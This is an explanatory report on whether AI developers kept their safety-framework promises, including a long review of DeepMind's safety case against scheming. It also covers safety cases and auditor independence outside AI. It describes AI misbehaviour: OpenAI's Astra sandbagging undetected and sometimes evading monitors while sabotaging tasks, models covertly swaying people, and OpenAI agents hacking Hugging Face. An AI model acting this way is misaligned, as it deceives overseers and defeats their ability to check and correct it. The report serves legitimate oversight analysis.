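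The allegation is more serious for loss of control, because two other sentences in the framework lack the qualifier. OpenAI wrote that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk. It also wrote that, when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". It called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and warned that they might change substantially, but a company can still apply provisional tiers. OpenAI also excluded AI self-improvement from that caveat.

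If OpenAI made the estimate for Astra, California's law requires it to publish a summary of the results. If it didn't, its statement about what it currently does was wrong for its most capable model. OpenAI could answer that the card's long alignment section is that summary, since the law doesn't require a particular heading or a number from one to three. The Preparedness Framework also covers some of the subject. Stelling and colleagues credited OpenAI with breaking autonomy risks into parts, such as deliberate underperformance in tests and undermining safeguards.

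Stating Astra's tier would still have given readers information that they can't easily get from the alignment results. A model is in tier 2 if it can do complex, sustained work about as well as an expert and can "reliably evade detection" across several kinds of test. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, but it evaded the monitors only sometimes when sabotaging tasks. OpenAI is better placed than anyone else to judge whether that counts as "reliably". It published the measurements without that judgement, so readers have to guess whether it thought Astra had reached tier 2.

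The tier might not have changed the safeguards. Forlini writes that OpenAI committed to different protections at each tier, but the framework does not list protections by tier. OpenAI promises measures "appropriate" to the model and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it does not quantify those levels. Stelling and colleagues found the same gap across the industry.

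On the published evidence, OpenAI probably did not break a promise to publish four ratings, because it never clearly made one. The Midas Project reasonably argues that OpenAI should have published a recognisable conclusion about loss of control. To settle this, someone would have to see the model report and find out whether OpenAI's safety staff reviewed the tiers before the release.

### Other alleged breaches

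The Midas Project made a similar complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, before OpenAI wrote the newer framework. The model was OpenAI's first with a "High" cybersecurity rating, and the Midas Project argued that under the Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which this one couldn't. Gallagher notes that OpenAI also admitted it had no robust way to test for that ability.

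OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law GPT-5.3-Codex AI model watchdog claims* (Nolan, 2026), and had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. Even if OpenAI had always intended this reading, it was explaining the rule in the same document it used to show that it had followed the rule. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, examined the framework's original wording and concluded that it wasn't ambiguous.

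Google's dispute was about what counts as a new model. Its framework calls for fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February 2026, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also done further safety tests, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that model. If so, Google may well have done the tests, but users had the model for seven days before its card was published.

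xAI gave itself less room to argue. In August 2025 it published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger in a model that acts on its own than in one that only chats. This is the clearest of these cases because the rule contained a number, and anyone could compare it with the result. It predates California's law, so xAI could not have faced a fine under it.

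Another question about OpenAI concerns a model it was using internally. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quoted the head of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who thought the models involved had already reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's specific question about this. It later wrote in Astra's system card that it had decided "soon after" the incident that Astra might be Critical, and had then strengthened its internal safeguards. This supports the Midas Project's view of how capable OpenAI's models had become, but not necessarily the claim that OpenAI knew this before the attack.

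After the hacking, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September about the agents and about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of what went wrong. He also complained that Astra was even less auditable than earlier models. OpenAI had disclosed six days earlier, in the system card, that Astra was harder to monitor. The letter predates Forlini's report of the missing tiers, so it wasn't a response to them. Gallagher points out that when there is a dispute about what a framework requires, no independent body can settle it before the model ships.

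## What outside reviewers find in developer-written safety cases

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it and decided that the test results gave only weak support for the conclusions that mattered in practice. DeepMind had already raised half of the specific doubts they listed. Outside AI, an inquiry into a military air crash showed how badly safety cases can go wrong. There is some evidence that safety cases made offshore oil platforms safer, but less evidence than we might expect for such a widely used method.

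### How a safety case fits together

Developers writing a safety case start with a broad claim and break it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The two claims below it are that the system would not help people carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The developer must also argue that these two claims, if true, are enough to establish the top one.

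A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the case. It may contradict a claim, as when someone shows that the model did help with a conventional attack. It may also show that the evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, a low score on a hacking test means little if the testers gave the model too little time. The developer can respond with better evidence, a narrower claim or a change to the system. It can also accept the remaining risk if it explains why that risk is acceptable.

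Small doubts about the parts of a safety case can add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, they would have been only about 70% confident in the conclusion. The calculation assumes that the doubts are independent, and a second, separate argument for the same claim could raise overall confidence. But a full safety case has many more than seven components.

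In its safety case, DeepMind makes an inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it can't cause the harm. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model may be able to cause the harm but argues that safeguards would prevent it.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

Researchers call it scheming when an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind considered a misaligned model, one that has such aims, in use inside the company. It focused on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge. The argument has two branches and a conclusion:

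1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The logic is valid, since a model that needs two things and lacks one of them will fail. Any serious objection must therefore dispute one of the two branches. DeepMind supported the first branch with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests. In one stealth test, the model had to do something subversive and then hide the evidence.

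### What the claim covers

For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues each spent about a day a week for three months on the review. DeepMind clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the team relied on public documents. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter the natural tendency of people who write a safety case to look for confirmation.

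DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers first had to work out what the claim meant. In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers set their own threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Without a specific threshold, a developer can answer any counter-example by saying that the harm wasn't severe enough.

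DeepMind also wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment" without saying whether this meant deployment within DeepMind or across Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail, so a mistake there could spread much further than one within DeepMind. DeepMind did not specify which teams would use the model, what tools it would have or who would monitor it.

The tools matter because DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself. The reviewers sketched a realistic internal system with eleven components, including memory, access controls, monitoring software and human approval, and concluded that the tests covered only one of them. A model might fail a test because it can't work out where a password is stored, for example, but in real use an engineer might have already put the password in its instructions. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to show that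 the model lacked both abilities, so that the safety case would still hold if the surrounding system supplied one of them.

DeepMind expected the safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. During that time, its engineers would be trying to improve the models' planning and awareness of context, which make a model more useful but also weaken the case. The reviewers asked for measurable signs that the case had expired. Their review came out almost a year after the case.

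### The comparison with human employees

DeepMind set the bar at top human-level stealth by analogy with its staff. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the best of them to succeed. In its diagram, DeepMind described the support for this premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning, with no formal threat model or worked examples.

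Outside reviewers offered two main counter-examples in which serious harm required no concealment. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to a powerful system and the usual checks missed the error.

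CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, while DeepMind was writing about deliberate sabotage. But a saboteur could submit the same faulty update on purpose, and colleagues would probably take it for a mistake until the damage was done. The saboteur would need to hide the motive, which is much easier than evading skilled investigators for months. DeepMind therefore probably set the stealth requirement too high, although the example doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have found and used such an opportunity.

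DeepMind had acknowledged several weaknesses in the analogy. An AI system can act faster than people, may have more opportunities to cause harm, and can write more code than people can properly review. A company may also relax oversight to save money. The reviewers added that the model might help write the monitoring software that later checks it or its successors.

### How much the tests showed

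The reviewers weighed each test result by asking how much more likely it would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They distinguished the model's performance in the tests from what it could do in real use.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth in DeepMind's tests | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
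| It does not reliably show situational awareness in DeepMind's tests | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

Only two of the five stealth tests were very informative. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. A third test measured long-term strategy, but a model could fail it simply by planning badly. The reviewers counted the other two as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected.

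Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness required the model to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model that understood its situation might also fail these tests because it used its tools poorly.

These ratings are judgements, which the reviewers declined to quantify because numbers would be too subjective. They also graded the case partly on how well it followed a method that one of them, Bloomfield, had helped develop. Some of their complaints, such as those about the layout of DeepMind's diagram, matter much less than the missing definition of harm.

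### What the review added

The reviewers also praised DeepMind's safety case for making a clear claim that avoided the harder problem of proving that the model's aims were good. They called the tests thoughtful and commended the decision to release them publicly. They found DeepMind more open about how its argument worked and where it might fail than developers usually are when they publicly justify releasing a frontier model.

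DeepMind had already identified ten of the 20 defeaters in the review's main list. It considered them important but still expected its safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

The outside reviewers mainly added questions about the scope of the claim and counterexamples to the oversight premise. They noticed many of the problems on their first reading, so a much shorter review might have caught a good share of them. Even a short review might not fit a company's release schedule, though.

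The reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case informed the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or was a piece of research. DeepMind cited it in the model card, but described its approach to misalignment as exploratory in a later version of its safety framework. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind only meant to demonstrate a method. If DeepMind relied on it for the release, the gaps are serious for a model that its staff might use on important systems.

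### Whether tests of behaviour are enough

Better tests might not solve the problem. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that no test of a model's outputs can establish that the model has no hidden aims. A model with no hidden aim and a model that conceals its aim whenever it suspects a test would both pass, and their test records would look the same. They accept that tests can show that a model has an ability, or measure something narrow such as bias, but they object to using a pass as proof that something is absent.

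DeepMind's claim was about ability, but it faces a similar difficulty because a model might deliberately fail a test, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind's results are good evidence of inability only if the model could not have faked them, and faking them would take some of the abilities that the tests were meant to rule out. This may have seemed a remote concern for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is more pressing for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which could sandbag undetected in OpenAI's tests.

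The reviewers of DeepMind's case also raise a statistical objection. Engineers of systems that could cause severe harm often aim for a failure probability of around one in a billion. To be 95% confident of meeting that target through testing alone, a developer would need about three billion realistic trials without a failure. That target may be unreasonable for AI, but the calculation shows why a few dozen tests can't support a claim that something "could not" happen.

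Aviation and medicine also rely on tests and safety cases, and regulators act on the results. But Seth and Sankarapu argue that engineers in those fields understand the likely failures much better, and that physics or chemistry limits what their products can do. Developers could instead use a control argument, in which they assume that the model may be misaligned and show that the safeguards would still hold. Seth and Sankarapu think this is useful but answers a different question, because laws often concern the model itself.

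They overstate this point for California. SB 53 doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden aims, so a good control argument could be a sensible way to comply. It may also be the only realistic option for a model such as Astra, whose developer already considers it capable of serious cyberattacks.

Seth and Sankarapu propose examining the model's internals. They cite a study in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if a model gave ten deceptive answers among 10,000, such a probe would also flag about 100 honest ones. Outside evaluators also don't usually have the access needed to run one.

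Critics also worry that internal evidence could give false reassurance, because a probe can work reliably without detecting what its designers think it detects. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They would combine probes with tests that change parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and with comparisons of the model before and after safety training. Seth and Sankarapu would have governments ask developers to prove less if outsiders can't reproduce such results. They would also revise their position if, over the next two or three years, ordinary tests routinely caught hidden aims before release.

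Feakins and colleagues, who criticised AI safety cases for starting with a finished model, also question supporters' frequent appeals to the long use of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. That record is a reason to trust an AI safety case only if the developer also adopts the methods behind it, such as identifying hazards before development and recording how each decision reduced them. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons could consider what to leave out of the training data, then add safeguards for what remains and record the risk it has accepted.

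The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases encourages bad reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. Both sides want to avoid safety cases whose conclusions are decided in advance.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The aircraft's original manufacturer had finished a safety case for it the year before the crash. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation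 of Deviance*.

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and believed it had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the case became a "tickbox" exercise, according to the summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

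Haddon-Cave said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the safety case had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel and very hot pipes were close together. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base had helped to write the case, and very few knew that it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

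The Nimrod case doesn't support handing the work to consultants, because outsiders wrote it. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed services to write their own cases, with a major role for the crews and engineers who knew the aircraft. He also wanted the cases to be short, clear and focused on the worst dangers. Outside reviewers are still useful for challenging what insiders write. DeepMind's researchers knew their model far better than the reviewers did, but the reviewers had no reason to accept the comparison with employees.

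Haddon-Cave also complained that auditors tended to check process rather than substance. The inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard the same criticism from a former railway inspector, who said auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Illinois could have the same problem, since its auditors will judge each AI developer against the developer's own framework.

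Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable" when people used them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. The Ministry of Defence accepted most of his recommendations, but Feakins and colleagues report that it later rejected risk cases.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

We can't tell from one disaster whether safety cases usually help. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, found little serious research on whether safety cases make systems safer. Companies rarely publish them, and no one is likely to pay to build the same expensive system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Much of the existing evidence comes from interviews and accounts of successful projects. Habli and colleagues, who have worked on safety cases for years, don't conclude that the method fails, and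 they point out that researchers haven't properly tested most other safety practices either. They argue that safety cases should be compared with alternatives such as detailed technical rules, which might prevent more accidents for the same money.

The best evidence comes from offshore oil and gas. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. In 1992 the British government responded with regulations that made it an offence to run an offshore installation without a safety case accepted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator.

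By the end of November 1995, the HSE had accepted all 225 safety cases submitted for existing installations, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. But it accepted many of them only after the operators had committed to major improvements, which is fairly direct evidence that the process changed physical conditions on the platforms. The process also depended on a power that DeepMind's reviewers didn't have, since an operator could not legally continue without an accepted case.

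It is harder to say how many accidents this prevented. An official 1995 evaluation estimated that the regime had cut the average risk to an individual worker by about 70%. The figure came from a sample of the operators' own numbers, and operators had reason to show that their spending had worked.

Researchers led by the University of Aberdeen later studied leaks of oil and gas, which can cause fires like the one on Piper Alpha. Energy Voice reported that they found leaks fell by an average of 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, after accounting for factors such as the age and type of installation. They attributed the fall to the safety case regime. If the decline was steady, it adds up to about 40% over the period. But the data begin three years after the regulations, so they don't show the earlier trend. Other sweeping changes the government made after the disaster could also have contributed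 to the fall.

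## How independent the reviewer is

Reviewers can be independent in some ways and dependent in others. Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights decides what to publish and takes advice from an outside lawyer, but a member of the governing party always chairs it. After the committee criticised several laws in 2014, the government installed a new chair, and for months the committee avoided saying clearly that any law was incompatible with human rights. An experiment in India gives stronger evidence that independence matters. Pollution auditors reported much more honestly once the factories no longer chose or paid them, and the factories then polluted less. Most outside reviewers of AI models still rely on the developer for access, and few can delay a release.

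### The parts of independence

Suppose a restaurant chain wants to show that its kitchens are clean. If it chooses the inspector, it can choose a lenient one. If it pays the inspector, the inspector has a reason to keep it happy. An inspector who can't open the fridge will miss the spoiled meat, and one who needs permission to publish may find it without customers ever hearing about it. A published warning also comes too late for people who ate there the day before. To protect them, the inspector would have needed the power to close the kitchen.

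A reviewer's independence depends on who appoints them, who pays them, what they may see, whether they may publish and whether they can delay the decision. Strength on one of these points doesn't make up for weakness on another. A state inspector with no ties to a restaurant chain is little use if the chain decides which kitchens to unlock. Independence is also different from knowledge, since the chain's own cooks aren't independent but probably know best where the dirt is.

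### Who sits on the Australian committee

Under the 2011 Act, as published on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024), each House appoints six of its own members to the PJCHR. The Act excludes ministers, presiding officers and their deputies. The parties choose the members. *The Resolution of appointment for the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights* (Parliament of Australia), which contains the rules made in July 2025, lets the government nominate six members. The opposition, the Greens, smaller parties and independents fill the other six places.

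The committee must elect a government member as its chair. The chair has a casting vote if the members tie, so the government's side wins any vote that follows party lines. The deputy chair comes from the other side, and the committee can't deliberate unless at least one member from each side is present.

Members are free to disagree with their party. Hutchinson quotes a chair explaining that the contents of a scrutiny report have never bound the members who produced it. A government member can therefore agree that a bill violates the right to privacy and vote for it a week later. This makes it easier for the member to reach an honest finding, but the finding is also less likely to affect the vote.

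All 20 scrutiny reports from August 2016 to March 2018 were unanimous, although half of the committee's ten members belonged to the government. We can't tell from the unanimity whether the members accepted their lawyers' analysis or softened the wording until nobody objected.

The committee's legal advice is more independent than its membership. The committee has a part-time external adviser, and its secretariat includes specialists in international human rights law. The committee needs the two presiding officers' approval to appoint counsel, but the department that wrote the bill has no formal role in the appointment. According to the committee's membership list, the adviser in 2017 was Aruna Sathanapally, whose book on human rights rulings Hutchinson cites. The adviser can tell members that a bill breaches a treaty, but the members decide what the committee concludes.

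### What the committee can see, publish and delay

The committee can call for witnesses and documents, but it usually writes to the minister and waits for a reply. In 2015–16, ministers and other sponsors sent only 8% of their replies by the date it had requested. The committee then began announcing the date on which it would report, with or without a reply, and published a register of who had replied. By the end of 2017, 30% of replies were arriving on time. Hutchinson credits these two measures because the committee had changed nothing else that could explain the improvement.

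Fletcher and Coles report that the share rose above 70% in 2020 and 2021. Some of that rise may come from a change in counting, because until 2018 the committee treated a reply as late even if it had granted the minister an extension.

A minister can still decline to answer. In December 2018 Parliament passed a bill that let the foreign minister authorise officers of ASIS, Australia's overseas intelligence service, to use force abroad. The committee asked the minister for more information but got no response. In April 2019 the committee reported that it could not finish its assessment, as Adam Fletcher recounts. It still didn't know how broad the authorisations could be or what was in the guidelines for using them.

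A small procedural power can help a reviewer get timely replies. If a minister hasn't answered questions from the Senate's Scrutiny of Bills Committee, another committee that checks bills, any senator can ask the minister why. In the first year of this rule, the share of late replies fell from 44% to 22%. Hutchinson suggested a similar rule for the PJCHR.

The PJCHR can publish its reports without a minister's permission. It can examine any Act or new bill, but it needs a referral from the Attorney-General for a broader inquiry. Adam Fletcher recommends letting it investigate systemic problems on its own initiative.

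It can't hold up a bill. By contrast, when the Senate refers a bill to one of its legislation committees, senators normally have to wait for the committee's report before continuing with the bill.

### A new chair after the findings of 2014

The PJCHR's first 33 reports were unanimous. The next three, the last two of 2014 and the first of 2015, contained dissents, according to legal scholar Fergal Davis's Guardian article *Human rights in Australia will become a political plaything without consensus* (2015). The dissenters were all government members who thought the majority had been too critical.

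They first disagreed about a rule that let officials print a person's previous names on the back of a citizenship certificate. The majority worried that this could reveal that someone had changed gender. Three government members replied that people rarely have to show the certificate. Two of them later objected to a finding that some budget measures might fall more heavily on women. One then dissented alone over the right to social security.

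Two other government members, including Senator Dean Smith, who had chaired the committee since the previous year's reports, did not join these dissents. Davis took some comfort from this, because it meant the committee had not yet split between government and opposition.

In early March 2015 Philip Ruddock, a veteran member of the governing Liberal Party, became the committee's chair. Williams and Reynolds describe this as the government's response to a series of 2014 reports that found laws incompatible with human rights. They may be right, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The prime minister had dismissed Ruddock as the government's chief whip a few weeks earlier and may have wanted to find him another job. Davis, who feared that repeated dissent would destroy the committee's credibility, welcomed the appointment and hoped Ruddock would be "a steadying hand".

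Williams and Reynolds found that the committee made no unequivocal finding of incompatibility from Ruddock's first report to the end of their study in January 2016. It typically recorded that members had expressed several views, without saying which had prevailed.

Suppose nine of ten members think a surveillance bill breaches the right to privacy and one disagrees. From such a report, readers would learn only that some members saw a breach and others didn't, just as they would if the committee had split five to five. A minister could quote the favourable view and ignore the other. Readers could still study the arguments, but they wouldn't know which the committee judged better.

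The committee's 2015 membership list suggests one reason for the change. It had five government members (Ruddock, Smith and the three men who had dissented) and five others. If those five government members had voted together, the committee would have tied, and a chair's casting vote could have made the government's view the official conclusion. Recording both views may have been a compromise that kept the criticism in the report.

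Ruddock's committee was still critical in its legal analysis. In *New and continuing matters*, a chapter of a 2015 report, it examined the bill to strip dual nationals of their citizenship for terrorism and related conduct. The government had argued that the bill didn't limit anyone's right to leave a country, because a person who lost Australian citizenship could perhaps get travel documents elsewhere, but the committee disagreed. It pointed out that people could lose citizenship automatically, without a conviction, and that the list of offences included damaging government property, which might cover graffiti. It also found no evidence in the statement of compatibility that existing powers were inadequate.

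This was an initial report, so the committee ended by asking the minister for more information, as it would have under any chair. The report is therefore good evidence that the committee's lawyers could still publish severe criticism under Ruddock, but it doesn't show whether members would endorse that criticism in a final report.

In 2016, a former member of the committee's staff wrote in an online reply to Williams and Reynolds that that year's reports had included unequivocal findings of incompatibility. The commenter suggested that careful drafting and good arguments could still produce consensus "regardless of who is in the Chair". The committee's membership list for May 2016 shows Ruddock still as chair and Smith still as a member. So the change of chair didn't permanently stop the committee from making clear findings. But a year of vague reports may be enough for a government that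 wants to pass a few contentious laws.

### A second change of chair

In September 2019 the committee raised "serious concern" about a government bill to repeal the medevac law, which allowed sick asylum seekers in offshore detention to come to Australia for treatment. Members from both main parties supported its report, and the Liberal chair, Ian Goodenough, signed it off.

On 16 October Senator Sarah Henderson replaced him. She had publicly opposed the medevac law earlier that year. SBS News' *Medevac critic and Liberal senator appointed to chair parliamentary human rights committee* cited a report by the ABC, the national broadcaster, that the prime minister had chosen her personally. The committee formally elects its chair, but the election means little if the prime minister can decide the result in advance.

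The timing again looks suspicious, but there is no direct evidence that the government was punishing the committee. The committee also continued to criticise the government, as in its unanimous report on ParentsNext in 2021. Replacing the chair may still discourage their successor from signing a critical report, and we wouldn't expect that effect to appear in the minutes.

### How the British committee handles disagreement

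Members of Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights can't write dissenting reports, according to Williams and Reynolds. A member who disagrees can decline to vote for the committee's report, and the committee records this. The report always has a conclusion, and readers can see who opposed it.

The British rule would have prevented the vague reports of 2015, but it wouldn't have guaranteed critical ones. A majority that wanted to protect the government could still approve a bad bill in clear language. The rule also deprives readers of the minority's reasons, which can be useful if the minority is right.

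The British committee can also choose its chair more freely. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (2024) elects its chair from among all its members, and in December 2024 it chose Lord Alton, a member of the House of Lords who belongs to no party. In Australia, the chair must be a government member, so he would not have been eligible.

Party managers still influence who becomes a member. The House of Commons votes on a list of names from its Committee of Selection. This can take time, and a committee without members can't review anything. In 2015 the Lords appointed its members on 16 July, but an MP objected when the Commons list first came up in September, and the House was still debating it on 21 October, according to Parallel Parliament (2015).

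### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

We can't learn how much independence matters from these parliamentary cases, because governments don't choose chairs at random. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan could answer a similar question more directly with an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a different system for two years, while the others continued as before.

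The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as we would expect if they were choosing numbers that would pass.

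Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people.

The factories then reduced their pollution by a modest average of about 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, whose owners also had the most to fear from the regulator. The study is unusually complete for research on auditing because it measures how auditors' incentives affected both their reports and the factories' pollution.

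We can't tell which part of the new system accounted for most of its effect, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. The repeat measurements may have been essential. An auditor who knows that someone else might measure the same chimney next week has a good reason to be careful, whoever pays them.

The regulator's power also mattered, because it could order a factory to close if an honest report showed serious violations. If nobody had acted on the reports, the factories would have had less reason to clean up.

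### Self-assessed and audited controls in American companies

The second study compares self-assessment with an outside audit more directly. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, managers of American public companies must state whether their internal controls work. Internal controls are procedures that prevent mistakes and fraud in the accounts, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. Larger companies must also get an outside auditor's opinion on the controls. Companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares are generally exempt from the audit, so readers have to rely on the managers' assessment.

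Ge, Koester and McVay studied this exemption in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (2017). Nobody can count weaknesses that companies don't disclose, so the researchers estimated statistically which self-assessing companies had probably described weak controls as effective. They then estimated what happened to those companies' earnings and share prices.

From 2007 to 2014, the exemption saved companies an estimated $388 million in audit fees. The researchers estimated that companies that failed to disclose and fix weak controls lost $719 million in earnings over the same period. They also estimated that share prices were slow to reflect these problems, which delayed a total fall of $935 million in market value.

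The lost earnings are a better measure of the cost, and they alone were nearly twice the savings in fees. It would be a mistake to add the loss from the delayed fall in share prices, because the delay mainly hurt people who bought too early and helped those who sold to them.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because the law exempted companies by size, not at random. Small companies differ from large ones in many ways, and a company with bad controls may also have bad managers who would have lost money anyway. The researchers could adjust only for the differences they could measure.

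The study is still useful for AI because its outside auditors were not fully independent either. American companies choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarati factories did under the old system. Unlike in Gujarat, a national board inspects the audit firms and can punish bad work. Together, the two studies suggest that a paid auditor can improve on self-assessment, but that someone should check the auditor.

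### Safety committees inside AI companies

An AI company's own safety committee can have the power to stop a release, which most outside reviewers lack. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the Safety and Security Committee of its board could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The company's managers brief the committee on test results before major releases. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and not an OpenAI employee.

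Outsiders can't judge how well this works. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that he couldn't say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

Directors may also be unable to use their formal power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. The board had not given a dangerous model as its reason, so this was not a test of safety review. But future directors could see that they might lose their seats if they made a decision that the staff and investors opposed.

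### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In 2025 and 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published reviews of risk reports written by Anthropic. The first review covered the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its wishes in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic had judged this risk to be very low but not completely negligible. METR agreed but questioned some of Anthropic's evidence and reasoning.

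METR is fairly independent in its funding and in what it publishes. It doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It also published its disagreements with Anthropic under its own name. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case had much less contact with the developer, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* names METR's work as the closest comparison.

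Anthropic chose METR and decided what to show it. METR needs AI companies' cooperation to continue this kind of work, so it has something to lose even without a fee. It also could not make Anthropic withdraw a model.

Anthropic promised in its 2026 safety policy (version 3.0) that outside experts would review some of its later risk reports. It said the reviewers would have no major conflicts of interest and would see the reports with few or no redactions. This improves the reviewers' access, but Anthropic still appoints them.

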